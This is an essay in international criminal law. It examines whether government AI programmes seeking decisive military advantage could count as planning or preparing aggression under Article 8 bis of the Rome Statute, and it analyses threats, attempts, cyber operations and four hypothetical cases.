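# Whether state AI programmes seeking decisive military advantage could count as preparing aggression

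## The crime of aggression and the AI programmes in question

Under international criminal law, only the leaders of a state can commit the crime of aggression. They commit it by planning, preparing, starting or carrying out a grave and plainly illegal attack by their state on another. The judges at Nuremberg, who tried leaders of Nazi Germany after the Second World War, called waging aggressive war the supreme international crime, but neither they nor the judges at the parallel trial in Tokyo defined exactly what a war of aggression was. States agreed on a definition of the crime only in 2010. It is now in Article 8 bis of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

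The United States government speaks openly of winning a race for dominance in AI, and some strategists expect the winner to hold a military lead that no rival could counter. On the usual reading of Article 8 bis, officials who run a programme of that kind cannot be guilty of preparing aggression, whatever the programme's purpose, unless their state commits a grave and plainly illegal attack. Even then, the Court could try few of the relevant leaders, because it has no jurisdiction over aggression by nationals of states outside the treaty, which include the United States, China and Russia, unless the UN Security Council refers the situation.

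### The definition

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It defers to national courts that genuinely investigate and prosecute their own nationals for these crimes.

Kress (2017), a law professor at Cologne, recounts in the lecture *ICC Statute Article 8bis* that the delegates who founded the International Criminal Court in Rome in 1998 could not agree on a definition of aggression, so they named the crime and left it to be defined later. A working group produced a draft definition in 2009, and a conference in Kampala adopted it the next year. The amendments adopted there also contain the rules on jurisdiction, which took effect in July 2018.

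Under paragraph 1 of Article 8 bis, the crime of aggression requires both an act by a state and conduct by a person. The state must commit an "act of aggression", meaning a use of armed force against another state in breach of the UN Charter, and the act's "character, gravity and scale" must make it a "manifest violation" of the Charter. The person's conduct must be the "planning, preparation, initiation or execution" of that act. Under the leadership clause, the person must also be "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" the state's political or military action.

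Taken alone, the individual conduct element looks broad enough to cover work at an AI laboratory. Preparing an attack ordinarily means creating the conditions that make it possible, and the standard examples are acquiring weapons, recruiting and training troops, and persuading the public that war is necessary. A prosecutor needs to prove only one of planning, preparing, initiating or executing, so an official who prepared an attack and had no part in launching it can still be guilty. But governments acquire weapons and train troops all the time, mostly without attacking anyone. Such work is criminal only if the leader was preparing *an act of aggression*.

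Kress draws the consequence. Because planning and preparation may happen at a fairly early moment, he thinks it important that the state must in fact go on to commit the act. He adds that this is perhaps clearer in the third Element of the crime than in Article 8 bis itself, and lawyers still dispute how much that Element can settle. The Elements of Crimes are a companion text that the states parties adopted to help the Court interpret the Statute. In plain words, a prosecutor has to prove six things:

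1. The accused planned, prepared, initiated or executed an act of aggression.
2. The accused could effectively control or direct the political or military action of the state that committed the act.
3. The state committed the act: it used armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in some other way inconsistent with the UN Charter.
4. The accused knew the facts that made this use of force inconsistent with the Charter.
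5. The character, gravity and scale of the act made it a manifest violation of the Charter.
6. The accused knew the facts that made the violation manifest.

Elements 3 and 5 concern the state's act, and the other four concern the accused. Elements 4 and 6 require the accused to have known certain facts. The prosecutor need not show that the accused concluded that the attack was illegal, and "manifest" is an objective standard, so a leader's own opinion does not settle whether a violation was manifest. The elements do not specify how long before the attack the preparation must take place. This matters for AI because a government might spend years on a system before anyone decides what to do with it.

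### Decisive military advantage

A decisive military advantage is a lead so large that no rival could resist or retaliate effectively. Writers on AI also call it a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI), describes how AI might produce one at two levels. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance as well. For that, a state would need something like a "transparent ocean", in which it could find every nuclear submarine, or a way to locate all of a rival's mobile launchers, or a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

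They expect AI to deliver such things because they think a sufficiently capable system would speed up all military research at once. They ask the reader to imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A six-month lead at the start would then equal about five years of progress at the old pace, and the leader could keep widening the gap.

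The numbers illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it. The weakest part is the step from faster research to a working missile shield, because someone still has to build and test the hardware, and rivals will be watching. Barnett and Scher (2025) make a similar point from a very different position in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, and they describe a "US National Project" in order to argue against it. In their scenario, Washington takes increasingly direct control of American AI development, races to build systems far smarter than human experts, and may then use a decisive strategic advantage to impose its terms on everyone else. One possible failure they list is that superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything) might not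 break nuclear deterrence, because the rival could still strike back.

The scenario has some official precedent. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reject the idea because they expect China to respond with sabotage or worse. So both papers describe the pursuit of decisive advantage while opposing it.

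For the crime of aggression, what a state would do with the advantage matters more than whether AI can supply it. As an open research question, Barnett and Scher ask whether a successful project would have to destroy other countries' nuclear and AI arsenals, or could get its way without violence by demonstrating its capabilities, promising credibly to share the benefits and not to attack, or building very strong defences. They also suggest studying the history of international "strong-arming". A leader could fund the same research and build the same model in pursuit of any of these strategies, only some of which involve an act of aggression.

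### What governments say they are building

A state AI programme here means a frontier AI project that a government runs, directs or commissions, in its own laboratories or through companies. The most quotable statements about such programmes come from American officials, who most often use the word "dominance".

Much of the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 concerns commerce as well as security. In its preamble, quoted in Computer Weekly, President Trump called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. On the plan's website, the administration says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and security benefits.

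In a January 2026 memorandum for the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. He also set up seven projects. One, Agent Network, will develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in hours. A third, Project Grant, would change deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That phrase could cover almost anything from an exercise to a threat.

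The Department of War is largely a customer of AI companies. Hegseth wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and the department's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, lists Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok among the models for military personnel. This is quite different from the strategists' National Project, in which the government itself controls the race to superintelligence, but it still falls within the subject of this report because Hegseth also directs and commissions work on top of those models.

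Later announcements used stronger words. In April 2026 the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* promised "decisive decision advantage over near-peer adversaries". Decision advantage usually means deciding better and faster than an opponent, which is much less than leaving the opponent unable to resist. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) also gave decision advantage as the purpose of its work, and put "advancing deterrence" first among its priorities. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, gave its mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

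Stanley's sentence is the closest any of these officials has come to declaring that the goal is decisive military advantage. The new name adds less than it seems to, because the office's programmes continue as before and Marine Corps guidance on the change of vocabulary applies "super intelligence" to the same technologies that American law already calls artificial intelligence. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate.

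The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026, also has a more military name than its duties warrant. Trump had promised a body modelled on the Space Force, a branch of the armed services, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). He instead created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to keep the United States ahead. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its charter also requires it to review how the government handles breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) notes that it will not work as a research laboratory. Clayton's argument for the race was defensive: "The risk of not being first is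 high."

China's best-known public statements are older and differ in tone. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon and repeated the official line that China will never seek hegemony. Both texts predate the current generation of models, and neither is much of a guide to how the People's Liberation Army now plans to use them.

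Leadership, dominance and even decisive superiority are claims about what a state will be able to do. A plan to use force also needs at least a target and some idea of when or why to strike. No official in the American statements names a country to attack, a territory to take or a condition under which the United States would strike first, and several of the statements present the effort as deterrence. Governments do not publish their war plans, however, and Hegseth's memorandum has a classified annex, so the public record cannot show that no such plan exists. But the declared aim, on its own, is not an admission of planning an attack. If an attack did occur, prosecutors would no doubt examine the same declarations more closely.

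### Four hypothetical programmes

In all four cases below, a state runs an AI programme in pursuit of decisive military advantage, and its head of government approved the programme and has followed it closely. The rival state has neither attacked nor prepared to attack, and the Security Council has not authorised any action.

In Case 1, the state builds the strongest AI in the world, declares that it seeks dominance, and never uses force. This case is closest to what American officials have said publicly.

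In Case 2, the state threatens to disable its rival's defences, and the rival yields. Nobody fires a shot or damages a network. This is the kind of strong-arming Barnett and Scher have in mind, and a rational government with an overwhelming lead would arguably prefer it, since it gets the result without a war.

In case 3, an AI-run cyber operation disables the rival's nuclear command system and power grid, and people die, for instance in hospitals. No soldier crosses a border. The operation combines the cyberweapon for destroying infrastructure that Hendrycks and colleagues describe with an attack on the rival's ability to retaliate.

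In Case 4, the state invades its rival with conventional forces, and its commanders use a general-purpose system from the programme to plan and run the invasion. The engineers built the system for many uses, most of them civilian. Agent Network, which includes AI agents for campaign planning, is the closest published American project, though nothing in its description suggests an invasion. The invasion is clearly a use of armed force. It is harder to decide whether the head of government was already preparing it when the programme began, or was only building a very capable tool that later proved useful for an invasion.

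## Whether planning is a crime if no attack follows

Most lawyers think planning an act of aggression is a crime under Article 8 bis only if the attack takes place. They take "an act of aggression" to mean an act that the state carries out, and Element 3 supports this reading because it requires the prosecutor to prove that the act "was committed". On this reading, a head of government could order a plan for an unprovoked attack, pay for the AI systems it depends on and sign the final version, but would commit no crime under the Rome Statute until the attack began. However, the definition lists "planning" and "preparation" as alternatives to "execution", so read literally, it would make a leader who plans an act of aggression guilty even if the attack never comes.

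### The argument for punishing planning alone

Olasolo and Carcano (2017), in *The ICC Preventive Function with Respect to the Crime of Aggression*, defend the first reading. Olasolo is a law professor in Colombia who used to work at the Court, and Carcano was then a law student at his university. They begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires. They think an outside observer would have no doubt that the definition covers planning, even if the state never takes a first real step towards the attack.

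They believe the Court should help to prevent international crimes as well as punish them, by stepping in when there are tangible signs of a crime to come. Aggression is suited to this approach because it takes long preparation by the highest political and military ranks. Other governments usually know a good deal about it beforehand, but ignore or play down what they know. If the crime begins with the planning, the Prosecutor has a reason to act while the attack can still be prevented.

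Element 3 is the obvious obstacle because it requires that an attack follow. Olasolo and Carcano answer that under Article 9 of the Statute, the Elements must be consistent with the Statute and only help the Court interpret it. States cannot use the Elements to amend a definition. So if Article 8 bis makes planning a crime, Element 3 cannot add the requirement of an attack.

They also find it odd that the usual position treats planning a war more leniently than national law treats planning an illegal arms sale. Most countries punish people who agree to commit an ordinary crime or help to set one up, even if nobody goes through with it, and they rely heavily on such laws against drug trafficking, money laundering and terrorism.

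They are right about Article 9, but it supports their argument less than they suppose. Judges would have to disregard Element 3 if it contradicted Article 8 bis. But if Article 8 bis is open to both readings, there is no contradiction, and judges can use Element 3 to choose between them, which is the role Article 9 gives the Elements. So the argument depends on its first step, the claim that the words of Article 8 bis have only one natural meaning.

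### Why the usual reading requires an attack

It seems doubtful that planning is a crime if no attack follows, because the definition covers the planning of an act which, "by its character, gravity and scale, constitutes a manifest violation" of the UN Charter. An attack that never happened has no gravity or scale to measure. Judges could perhaps assess the attack described in the plan, which might not be hard if it was a finished plan for a full invasion. But military plans tend to include options and conditions, so a court would often have to guess which version the state would have carried out.

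The Statute's rules on jurisdiction are stronger evidence that planning is a crime only if an act of aggression follows. Article 15 bis, which covers cases that a member state refers to the Court or that the Prosecutor opens, gives the Court jurisdiction over a crime of aggression "arising from an act of aggression committed by a ...". Before investigating, the Prosecutor must also check whether the Security Council has determined that the state committed such an act. The objection that the Elements cannot amend the Statute does not apply here, because these words are in the Statute itself. However, they concern jurisdiction rather than the definition of the crime, and the separate article on Security Council referrals has no equivalent of the quoted phrase. Someone could still argue that planning alone is a crime that the Court can hardly ever try, but it would be strange for states to have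 agreed to that.

The drafting history also favours the second reading, though some of it is not entirely clear. States adopted the Elements at the same Kampala conference as the definition. Delegates had gone through a draft in New York a year earlier, and the Assembly of States Parties, the body in which the Court's member states meet, reported on the talks in *Informal inter-sessional meeting on the Crime of Aggression* (2009). According to the report, Element 3 contained the core of the definition of the state's act and could not change that definition, because of Article 9. The delegates therefore accepted the principle that Olasolo and Carcano invoke but still kept Element 3, so they evidently did not think that it added anything. However, the remark was mainly about which acts count as aggression, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of governments.

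Element 3 ends with "was committed" rather than beginning with "The State committed" because, as the chairman's note on the draft explains, the Elements keep the active voice for what the accused does. This explains the grammar but not the requirement that the act be committed. According to the same note, Element 1 implies "a degree of causation" between the accused's involvement and the occurrence of the state's act, and there can be no such causation if the act does not occur.

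The Court faced a similar problem after the Prosecutor sought the arrest of Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2008 for genocide among other crimes. The Elements for genocide require, as the Statute does not, that the conduct form part of a wider pattern or be capable of destroying the group by itself. In 2009 a majority of the judges ruling on the request held that they had to apply the Elements unless these irreconcilably contradicted the Statute. One decision by a divided chamber does not bind later judges, but judges who applied the same test would very probably uphold Element 3.

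On the usual reading, which requires an attack to follow, the words "planning" and "preparation" still have a purpose. The Assembly of States Parties' *The Crime of Aggression and Article 25, paragraph 3, of the Statute*, a discussion paper written for the drafters in 2005, explains that they made it possible to convict a leader whose own part had ended before the force began. The draft of that time required an actual use of force. Some delegates were inclined to drop the two words, and others asked whether early planners would then escape liability. The paper described an earlier draft and took no position on whether the final text should require a completed attack, so it does not settle what the words mean.

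In 1996 the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, finished a more explicit text, a draft code of crimes against peace and security. It covered leaders who take part in the "planning, preparation, initiation or waging of aggression committed by a State". The Commission explained that, because of the last four words, no individual could be responsible unless a state had in fact violated the ban on aggression. Defenders of the first reading can reply that Article 8 bis does not contain those four words. But the code shows how international lawyers understood the crime two years before the Rome conference, and nothing in the later drafting papers suggests that states meant to abandon that understanding.

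In *The crime of aggression after Kampala*, Ambos, a law professor and judge in Göttingen, reaches the same result from general customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding. He thinks custom supports punishing preparation "at best" when hostilities have begun. He also objects in principle, because the harm principle lets the state punish conduct only if it causes harm or violates an interest that the law protects, and preparation creates at most a risk of harm. He would have preferred no crime of planning or preparation at all, and he thinks requiring an actual attack makes the mistake less serious.

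Olasolo and Carcano reply that when the most senior officials of a state are planning an attack, and there are tangible signs of it, the interests of the threatened state and of international society already suffer. This is plausible for a plan that has come to light, since the threatened state may have to mobilise and its people may flee, but less convincing for one that nobody ever discovers. The comparison with arms dealers is weaker still, because people who arrange an illegal sale act unlawfully from the start, whereas general staffs all plan for wars their governments hope never to fight. Still, many countries punish some kinds of preparation despite the harm principle, so it cannot by itself show what Article 8 bis means.

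Scholars remain divided over what the law should be. Ambos cites Antonio Cassese, the first president of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, as a supporter of punishing the early stages of preparation. He cites Michael Glennon for nearly the opposite view, that responsibility for planning and preparation is far too broad. Under current law, the reading that requires an attack is clearly stronger, mostly because of the Statute's wording on jurisdiction, and Element 3 confirms it. If a judge were still in doubt, Article 22(2) would probably decide the matter, because it requires the Court to construe the definitions of crimes strictly and to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. To convict a leader over an attack that never happened, judges would have to find that Article 8 bis unambiguously allows it, although most lawyers read the article the other way.

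### Attempts and abandoned plans

The Statute also punishes attempts. Article 25(3)(f) covers a person who attempts a crime by taking "action that commences its execution by means of a substantial step", where the crime does not occur because of "circumstances independent of the person's intentions". The article's text is in CJAD's *Attempt*, a page in a database that compares national laws with the Rome Statute.

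It is unclear how far a person has to get towards committing the crime. Case Matrix Network, which publishes legal guides on international crimes, leaves open whether the accused must have completed one legal element of the crime or whether an act immediately before its execution is enough. On either test, paying for data centres, training a model or testing it in war games would come much too early to count.

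Aggression raises an extra difficulty because it involves two acts, the leader's and the state's, and either can remain unfinished. The Assembly of States Parties' discussion paper gives two examples in which the state attacks but the leader's own part is incomplete. In one, an official begins to take part in a planning meeting but is then kept from the actual decision. In the other, a top commander is about to give an important order during the war but cannot finish giving it. The paper calls such cases rather theoretical.

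The more sensitive question is whether a leader can attempt the crime when the state never attacks. The author asks whether, once armed forces have begun to move towards the target state's border, every leader involved has taken a substantial step. If so, aggression would become criminal earlier for all of them. The author doubts that the drafters of the rule on attempts considered attempts by a whole state, and sees good reasons to expect judges to refuse to apply the rule this way, but thinks it would be bold to predict this with certainty.

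Ambos takes a firmer view. He concludes that Article 8 bis requires an act of aggression that has actually occurred, because the drafters discussed threats and other preliminary steps by a state and left them out. He also points out that applying the rule on attempts to every word of the definition would make it a crime to attempt to plan, or to attempt to initiate, which he describes as an attempted attempt. He sees no reason for criminal law to intervene so early, and he notes that attempt has never played an independent role in international criminal trials.

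Element 3 does not quite settle the matter, because an attempt always lacks some element of the full crime. The hardest case for Ambos is probably a leader who orders an attack that his generals refuse to carry out. He has done everything he could, and only circumstances outside his control prevented the war. The same question would arise if an AI system malfunctioned after the order but before any weapon was launched. The wording of Article 25(3)(f) fits both situations rather well, but a court could go either way.

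Leaders who plan an attack that fails can be guilty of the completed crime, not just an attempt, provided that the attack was serious enough to be a manifest violation. The Statute requires a use of armed force, but the force need not succeed. A state has still attacked if it fires a hundred missiles and its rival intercepts every one, or if defenders drive its invading army back at the border.

Someone who completely and voluntarily gives up an attempt to commit a crime is not liable for the attempt. Under the usual reading, a leader who drops a plan before the attack hardly needs this exemption, because he has committed no crime. On Olasolo and Carcano's reading, planning is already the full crime, so the exemption, which covers only attempts, would not protect him even if he dropped the plan the next day.

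### How a later attack changes the position

Once an attack takes place, leaders can be prosecuted for having planned it. Suppose a head of government approves a plan to cripple a rival in 2027 and leaves office in 2028, and a successor carries out the plan in 2031. Until the attack, the first leader has committed no crime of aggression. In 2031 the prosecutor can charge both leaders, and the first can be guilty of preparing an attack that he had no power to order or stop by the time it happened. The Statute has no limitation period, so the delay does not protect him.

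The law already existed when he made the plan, and he could have known the legal consequences if someone used it, so this is not punishment after the fact, though it can look like it. An ordinary accomplice's liability also depends on what another person does next, and few people think that unfair. A man who lends a gun for a murder does not become an accomplice to murder if the borrower does not go through with it. The prosecutor would still have to show that the early work was preparation for the attack that took place, which is often difficult with a technology that has many uses.

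The requirement that the accused knew certain facts is also hard to apply to planning that comes before an attack. Under Element 4, the accused must have known the facts that made the use of force inconsistent with the Charter. At the Assembly of States Parties' 2009 meeting, some delegates preferred "establishing" to "established" in this Element because planning comes before the attack, but those who wanted the past tense used in the other Elements prevailed. The chairman's note gives examples of relevant facts, such as that the force was directed against another state, whether there was a Security Council resolution, and whether another state had attacked or was about to. Someone who in 2027 plans an attack for 2031 can know who the target is, but can only expect that there will be no resolution and no provocation when the attack comes. The Elements contain no rule on how certain the planner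 has to be.

### The first two cases

In Case 1 the state seeks dominance but never uses force, so on the usual reading its leaders are not guilty. Olasolo and Carcano's reading would probably not change this, because they would punish the planning of an act of aggression, and leaders can want dominance without planning to attack anyone.

The result changes if investigators later find that the government signed, but never carried out, a directive to destroy the rival's missile silos in a certain month. The head of government has then committed the crime on Olasolo and Carcano's reading, but not on the usual reading. A charge of attempt would not help the prosecutor, because nobody began to carry out the directive.

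In Case 2 the state threatens to disable its rival's defences and the rival gives way. On the usual reading this is again no crime, unless a threat can itself count as a use of armed force. On Olasolo and Carcano's reading, the answer would depend on whether the leader meant the threat. If his staff had prepared the strike and he would have ordered it had the rival refused, he planned an act of aggression, though a conditional one. The prosecutor would have to prove that he would have given the order, even though the rival never refused. Attempt fits poorly here too, because the leader was waiting for an answer and had not begun to attack.

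Case 2 is more troubling. The leader has gained by a threat what he might otherwise have gained by war, and the greater his advantage, the less likely he is to need the attack that would make him a criminal. The drafters knowingly left threats out, but they were probably not thinking of an advantage so large that a threat would nearly always work.

### What the Prosecutor could do before an attack

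Olasolo and Carcano want the Prosecutor to use preliminary examinations, in which the Prosecutor decides whether there is enough to justify a formal investigation. During an examination, the Prosecutor cannot use coercive measures and can request only some forms of help from member states. But the Prosecutor can open one without waiting for the Security Council or the General Assembly, which usually negotiate for a long time before acting. Olasolo and Carcano suggest using diplomatic channels and the media to draw attention to leaders' plans, while pointing out that leaders who abandon their plans could escape prosecution.

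The special conditions for aggression cases apply only after the Prosecutor's preliminary examination. A Prosecutor who concludes that there is a basis for an investigation must notify the UN Secretary-General. If the Security Council then makes no finding of aggression within six months, the Prosecutor needs permission from the Court's Pre-Trial Division to investigate. Olasolo and Carcano argue that these conditions do not limit how the Prosecutor conducts the preliminary examination.

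Their offer to leaders fits the usual reading, under which the crime requires an attack, better than their own. If planning alone is a crime, a leader who drops the plan is still guilty and has to trust the Prosecutor not to bring a case. Under the usual reading, the Prosecutor can truthfully tell the leader that he will not be guilty of aggression if he calls off the attack. So preventing attacks does not clearly require making planning alone a crime.

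The usual reading has its own drawback, however, because it would prevent the Prosecutor from opening an investigation into aggression before an attack. An investigation requires a reasonable basis to believe that a crime "has been or is being committed", and on this reading there is no crime of aggression until the attack begins. The Prosecutor could still warn publicly that the planning will become punishable if the attack takes place. In a conflict where war crimes are already under way, the Prosecutor could also examine those and mention the wider danger.

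It is uncertain whether publicity would stop anyone. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the American government published intelligence about the troop build-up and the likely invasion. This supports Olasolo and Carcano's premise that outsiders often know what is coming, but the publicity did not prevent the invasion. No prosecutor had threatened charges of aggression, and none could have, because Russia was not a member of the Court.

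The same gap would protect the leaders of the largest AI programmes. It also applies when the victim is a non-member state, according to *What is the crime of aggression?* by the Coalition for the ICC, a network of organisations that support the Court. Olasolo and Carcano accept that the Prosecutor cannot examine the major military powers effectively until they agree to let a court review their use of force.

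For a member state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction, the practical problem would be finding evidence of the programme's purpose. Satellites can photograph tanks near a border, but a data centre training a model for a first strike looks much the same from above as one training a model for hospitals. The Prosecutor would probably need documents or a witness from inside the programme to tell them apart.

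## Which uses of AI would count as an act of aggression

On the usual reading of Article 8 bis, a leader can be guilty only if the state has committed an act of aggression. Paragraph 2 defines that act as "the use of armed force by a State" against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other manner inconsistent with the UN Charter. Invading a country meets this definition whether or not AI is used to plan the invasion, but building a powerful AI system or threatening to use one does not. Cyberattacks are harder to classify, especially if they disable a rival's systems without killing anyone or causing physical damage.

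### The seven listed acts

After the general definition, paragraph 2 lists seven acts that qualify as aggression whether or not anyone has declared war:

- (a) invading or attacking another state's territory, occupying it as a result, or annexing it by force
- (b) bombarding another state's territory, or using any weapons against it
- (c) blockading another state's ports or coasts
- (d) attacking another state's land, sea or air forces, or its marine and air fleets
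- (e) using troops stationed in another state by agreement in ways that break the agreement, or keeping them there after it ends
- (f) letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression against a third state
- (g) sending armed bands or mercenaries to carry out attacks as grave as those above, or being substantially involved in such attacks

The drafters copied this list from Resolution 3314, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974. Wong (2016) explains in *The crime of aggression and public international law* that the resolution was non-binding guidance for the Security Council, and that critics doubted its wording was specific enough to make individuals criminally liable. She thinks this objection is somewhat weaker because the list defines only the state's act, and a leader is liable only if that act is also a manifest violation of the Charter. The drafters also had a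 practical reason to reuse the list, since governments had needed some 20 years to agree on the 1974 text and few delegates wanted to start again.

The drafters left out the resolution's other articles, including one that preserved the Charter's rules on lawful force. Wong records that some delegates therefore feared that even self-defence would look like aggression, and wanted to insert "unlawful" before "use of armed force". The word was not added, but the general definition probably solves the problem. Kress takes it to require a breach of Article 2(4) of the Charter, which prohibits the use of force between states, and lawful self-defence does not breach that article.

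Lawyers also disagree about whether the list is closed. Under Article 4 of the resolution, the list was not exhaustive and the Security Council could find other acts to be aggression. The drafters did not copy Article 4, so someone could argue that only the seven acts count. But Wong links the omission to the worry that the Security Council might get to decide an element of the crime. The text also provides that the seven acts qualify but does not exclude others. Kress thinks the better view is that they are examples, and that what matters is whether the state broke the ban on force. According to a 2008 report that Wong quotes, some delegations liked the draft partly because it was "sufficiently open to cover future forms of aggression".

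The open reading of the list seems stronger, but the dispute affects few of the AI attacks that people imagine. An unlisted act must still be a use of armed force, and most of these attacks, if they were armed force at all, would fit one of the seven descriptions. A closed list would matter if, for example, a state used AI to disable a rival's early-warning satellites, which are not on anyone's territory and are hard to describe as land, sea or air forces.

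### Building and owning powerful AI

In Case 1, the state builds the strongest AI in the world and never uses force. None of the seven acts covers this, even if the programme succeeds completely. Most of the routes to a strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe involve no force, so the rival could lose the ability to retaliate without being attacked.

The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states and is separate from the International Criminal Court, has been reluctant to treat armament alone as unlawful. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, it held that international law does not limit a state's level of armaments unless the state has accepted a limit, by treaty or otherwise.

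The judges considered weapons again in 1996, in an advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is lawful. Some governments had argued that merely possessing them was an unlawful threat. The judges accepted that possession may justify the inference that a state is prepared to use them, and that deterrence works only if the intention to use them is credible. But they thought that whether this amounts to an unlawful threat depends on the force the state has in mind. It would be unlawful if the state envisaged attacking another's territory or independence, or a defence that was bound to be unnecessary or disproportionate. They declined to rule on the policy of deterrence as such.

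By the same reasoning, a government that holds AI weapons to deter an attack is not making an unlawful threat unless its planned response would be illegal. The analogy is imperfect because nuclear deterrence developed between states that could destroy each other, whereas a state with a decisive advantage has much less need to deter. Its rival might reasonably question the purpose of that advantage, but the 1996 opinion contains no rule that makes such suspicion enough to establish an unlawful threat.

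### Threats and the rival that yields

In Case 2 the state threatens to disable its rival's defences and the rival gives in. Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force". Article 8 bis repeats much of that sentence but leaves out threats and adds the word "armed".

Under the 1996 opinion, threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. The judges gave the example of a state that threatens force to obtain territory or to make another state follow a particular political or economic path, and Case 2 is close to this. The state has broken the Charter, and its rival could demand reparation or complain to the Security Council, though neither would help much against a government with an overwhelming lead. But the head of government has not committed the crime of aggression, because the state did not use armed force.

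It would be difficult to interpret the word "use" as including threats. The International Law Commission's 1991 draft code of crimes included a separate crime of threatening aggression, which covered declarations and shows of force that gave a government good reason to expect an attack. The Commission dropped this crime before finishing the code in 1996. Since the drafters of Article 8 bis also chose to leave threats out, a judge who must construe the definition strictly could hardly add them.

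The state might, however, carry out a small attack to back up its threat, such as shutting down one of the rival's radar networks to prove that it can. A court would then have to decide whether this was a use of armed force.

The question is also harder if the rival gives up territory. Suppose it signs a treaty handing over a province and withdraws its army, and the other state's troops move in without fighting. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by an illegal threat or use of force. The troops would then have no valid permission to enter, and a prosecutor could call their arrival an invasion under (a).

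The German occupation of Czechoslovakia is a precedent of sorts. In March 1939 Hitler told the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, that German forces were about to invade. Hácha signed away his country's independence under this pressure, and German forces occupied the country almost without resistance. After the war, in the Ministries case, an American tribunal at Nuremberg treated the occupation as a crime against peace, the predecessor of the crime of aggression. The law it applied covered invasions as well as wars, and Article 8 bis(2) also covers invasions.

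A defence lawyer would answer that a void treaty is not armed force, and that the only annexation on the list is one "by the use of force". I think the prosecutor has the better argument if soldiers cross the border, since an invasion is still an invasion if the victim is too frightened to resist. If the state sends only civil servants to take over the province, or if the rival hands over its weapons or changes its government and nobody crosses the border, the state has only made a threat.

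### Cyber operations as armed force

Case 3 escalates things that already happen. Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem (2026), in *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes*, note that the Russian army has used cyber operations to shut down power grids in Ukraine, and that criminals already use generative AI to help run their own cyber operations. No court has yet tried a leader for aggression committed by such means.

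The most detailed treatment is *The Council of Advisers' Report on the Application of the Rome Statute* (2021), in which Liechtenstein's diplomats at the UN recorded the discussions of 15 international lawyers. They agreed that the word "armed" does not exclude cyber operations, because in 1996 the International Court of Justice had held that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". This inference is a little weak, because the 1996 opinion concerned nuclear bombs, which are weapons by any definition, and the judges did not have to decide whether a computer program could be one. The argument is stronger if it rests on what the program does. Poison gas is a weapon although it does not explode, and malware that makes a chemical plant release the same gas has much the same effect on the people nearby.

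The advisers found that a cyber operation might fit several acts on the list, including bombardment, blockade and an attack on another state's armed forces. The phrase "the use of any weapons" in (b) is probably the most useful to a prosecutor. Unlike the words on bombardment, it does not require the state to act through its armed forces, so it could cover malware operated by a civilian intelligence agency. The advisers thought (f) could apply as well, in which case a country that knowingly let an ally launch an AI-run attack from its data centres might itself commit aggression. They also mentioned armed bands, but left open what "sending" them would mean online. Calling a group of AI agents an armed band would stretch the term, and a prosecutor would not need to do so if the state itself ran the agents.

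In their *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025), the International Criminal Court's prosecutors took the view that an operation's effects matter and the technology used does not. Their example is a state that causes death, injury or physical damage by hacking the navigation systems of another state's military aircraft or ships. They called the position "less straightforward" for operations without such consequences, and said they would watch how governments' views developed. They also expected that, for now, a state would more probably use cyber operations alongside conventional force than alone, in which case the prosecutors would assess the whole campaign together.

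The office published that draft for consultation and issued the final policy on 3 December 2025. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the final policy maintains that aggression can be committed wholly or partly by cyber means. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* adds that the policy creates no new crimes and does not expand the Court's jurisdiction. The policy does not bind the judges, who have yet to decide a case on the subject.

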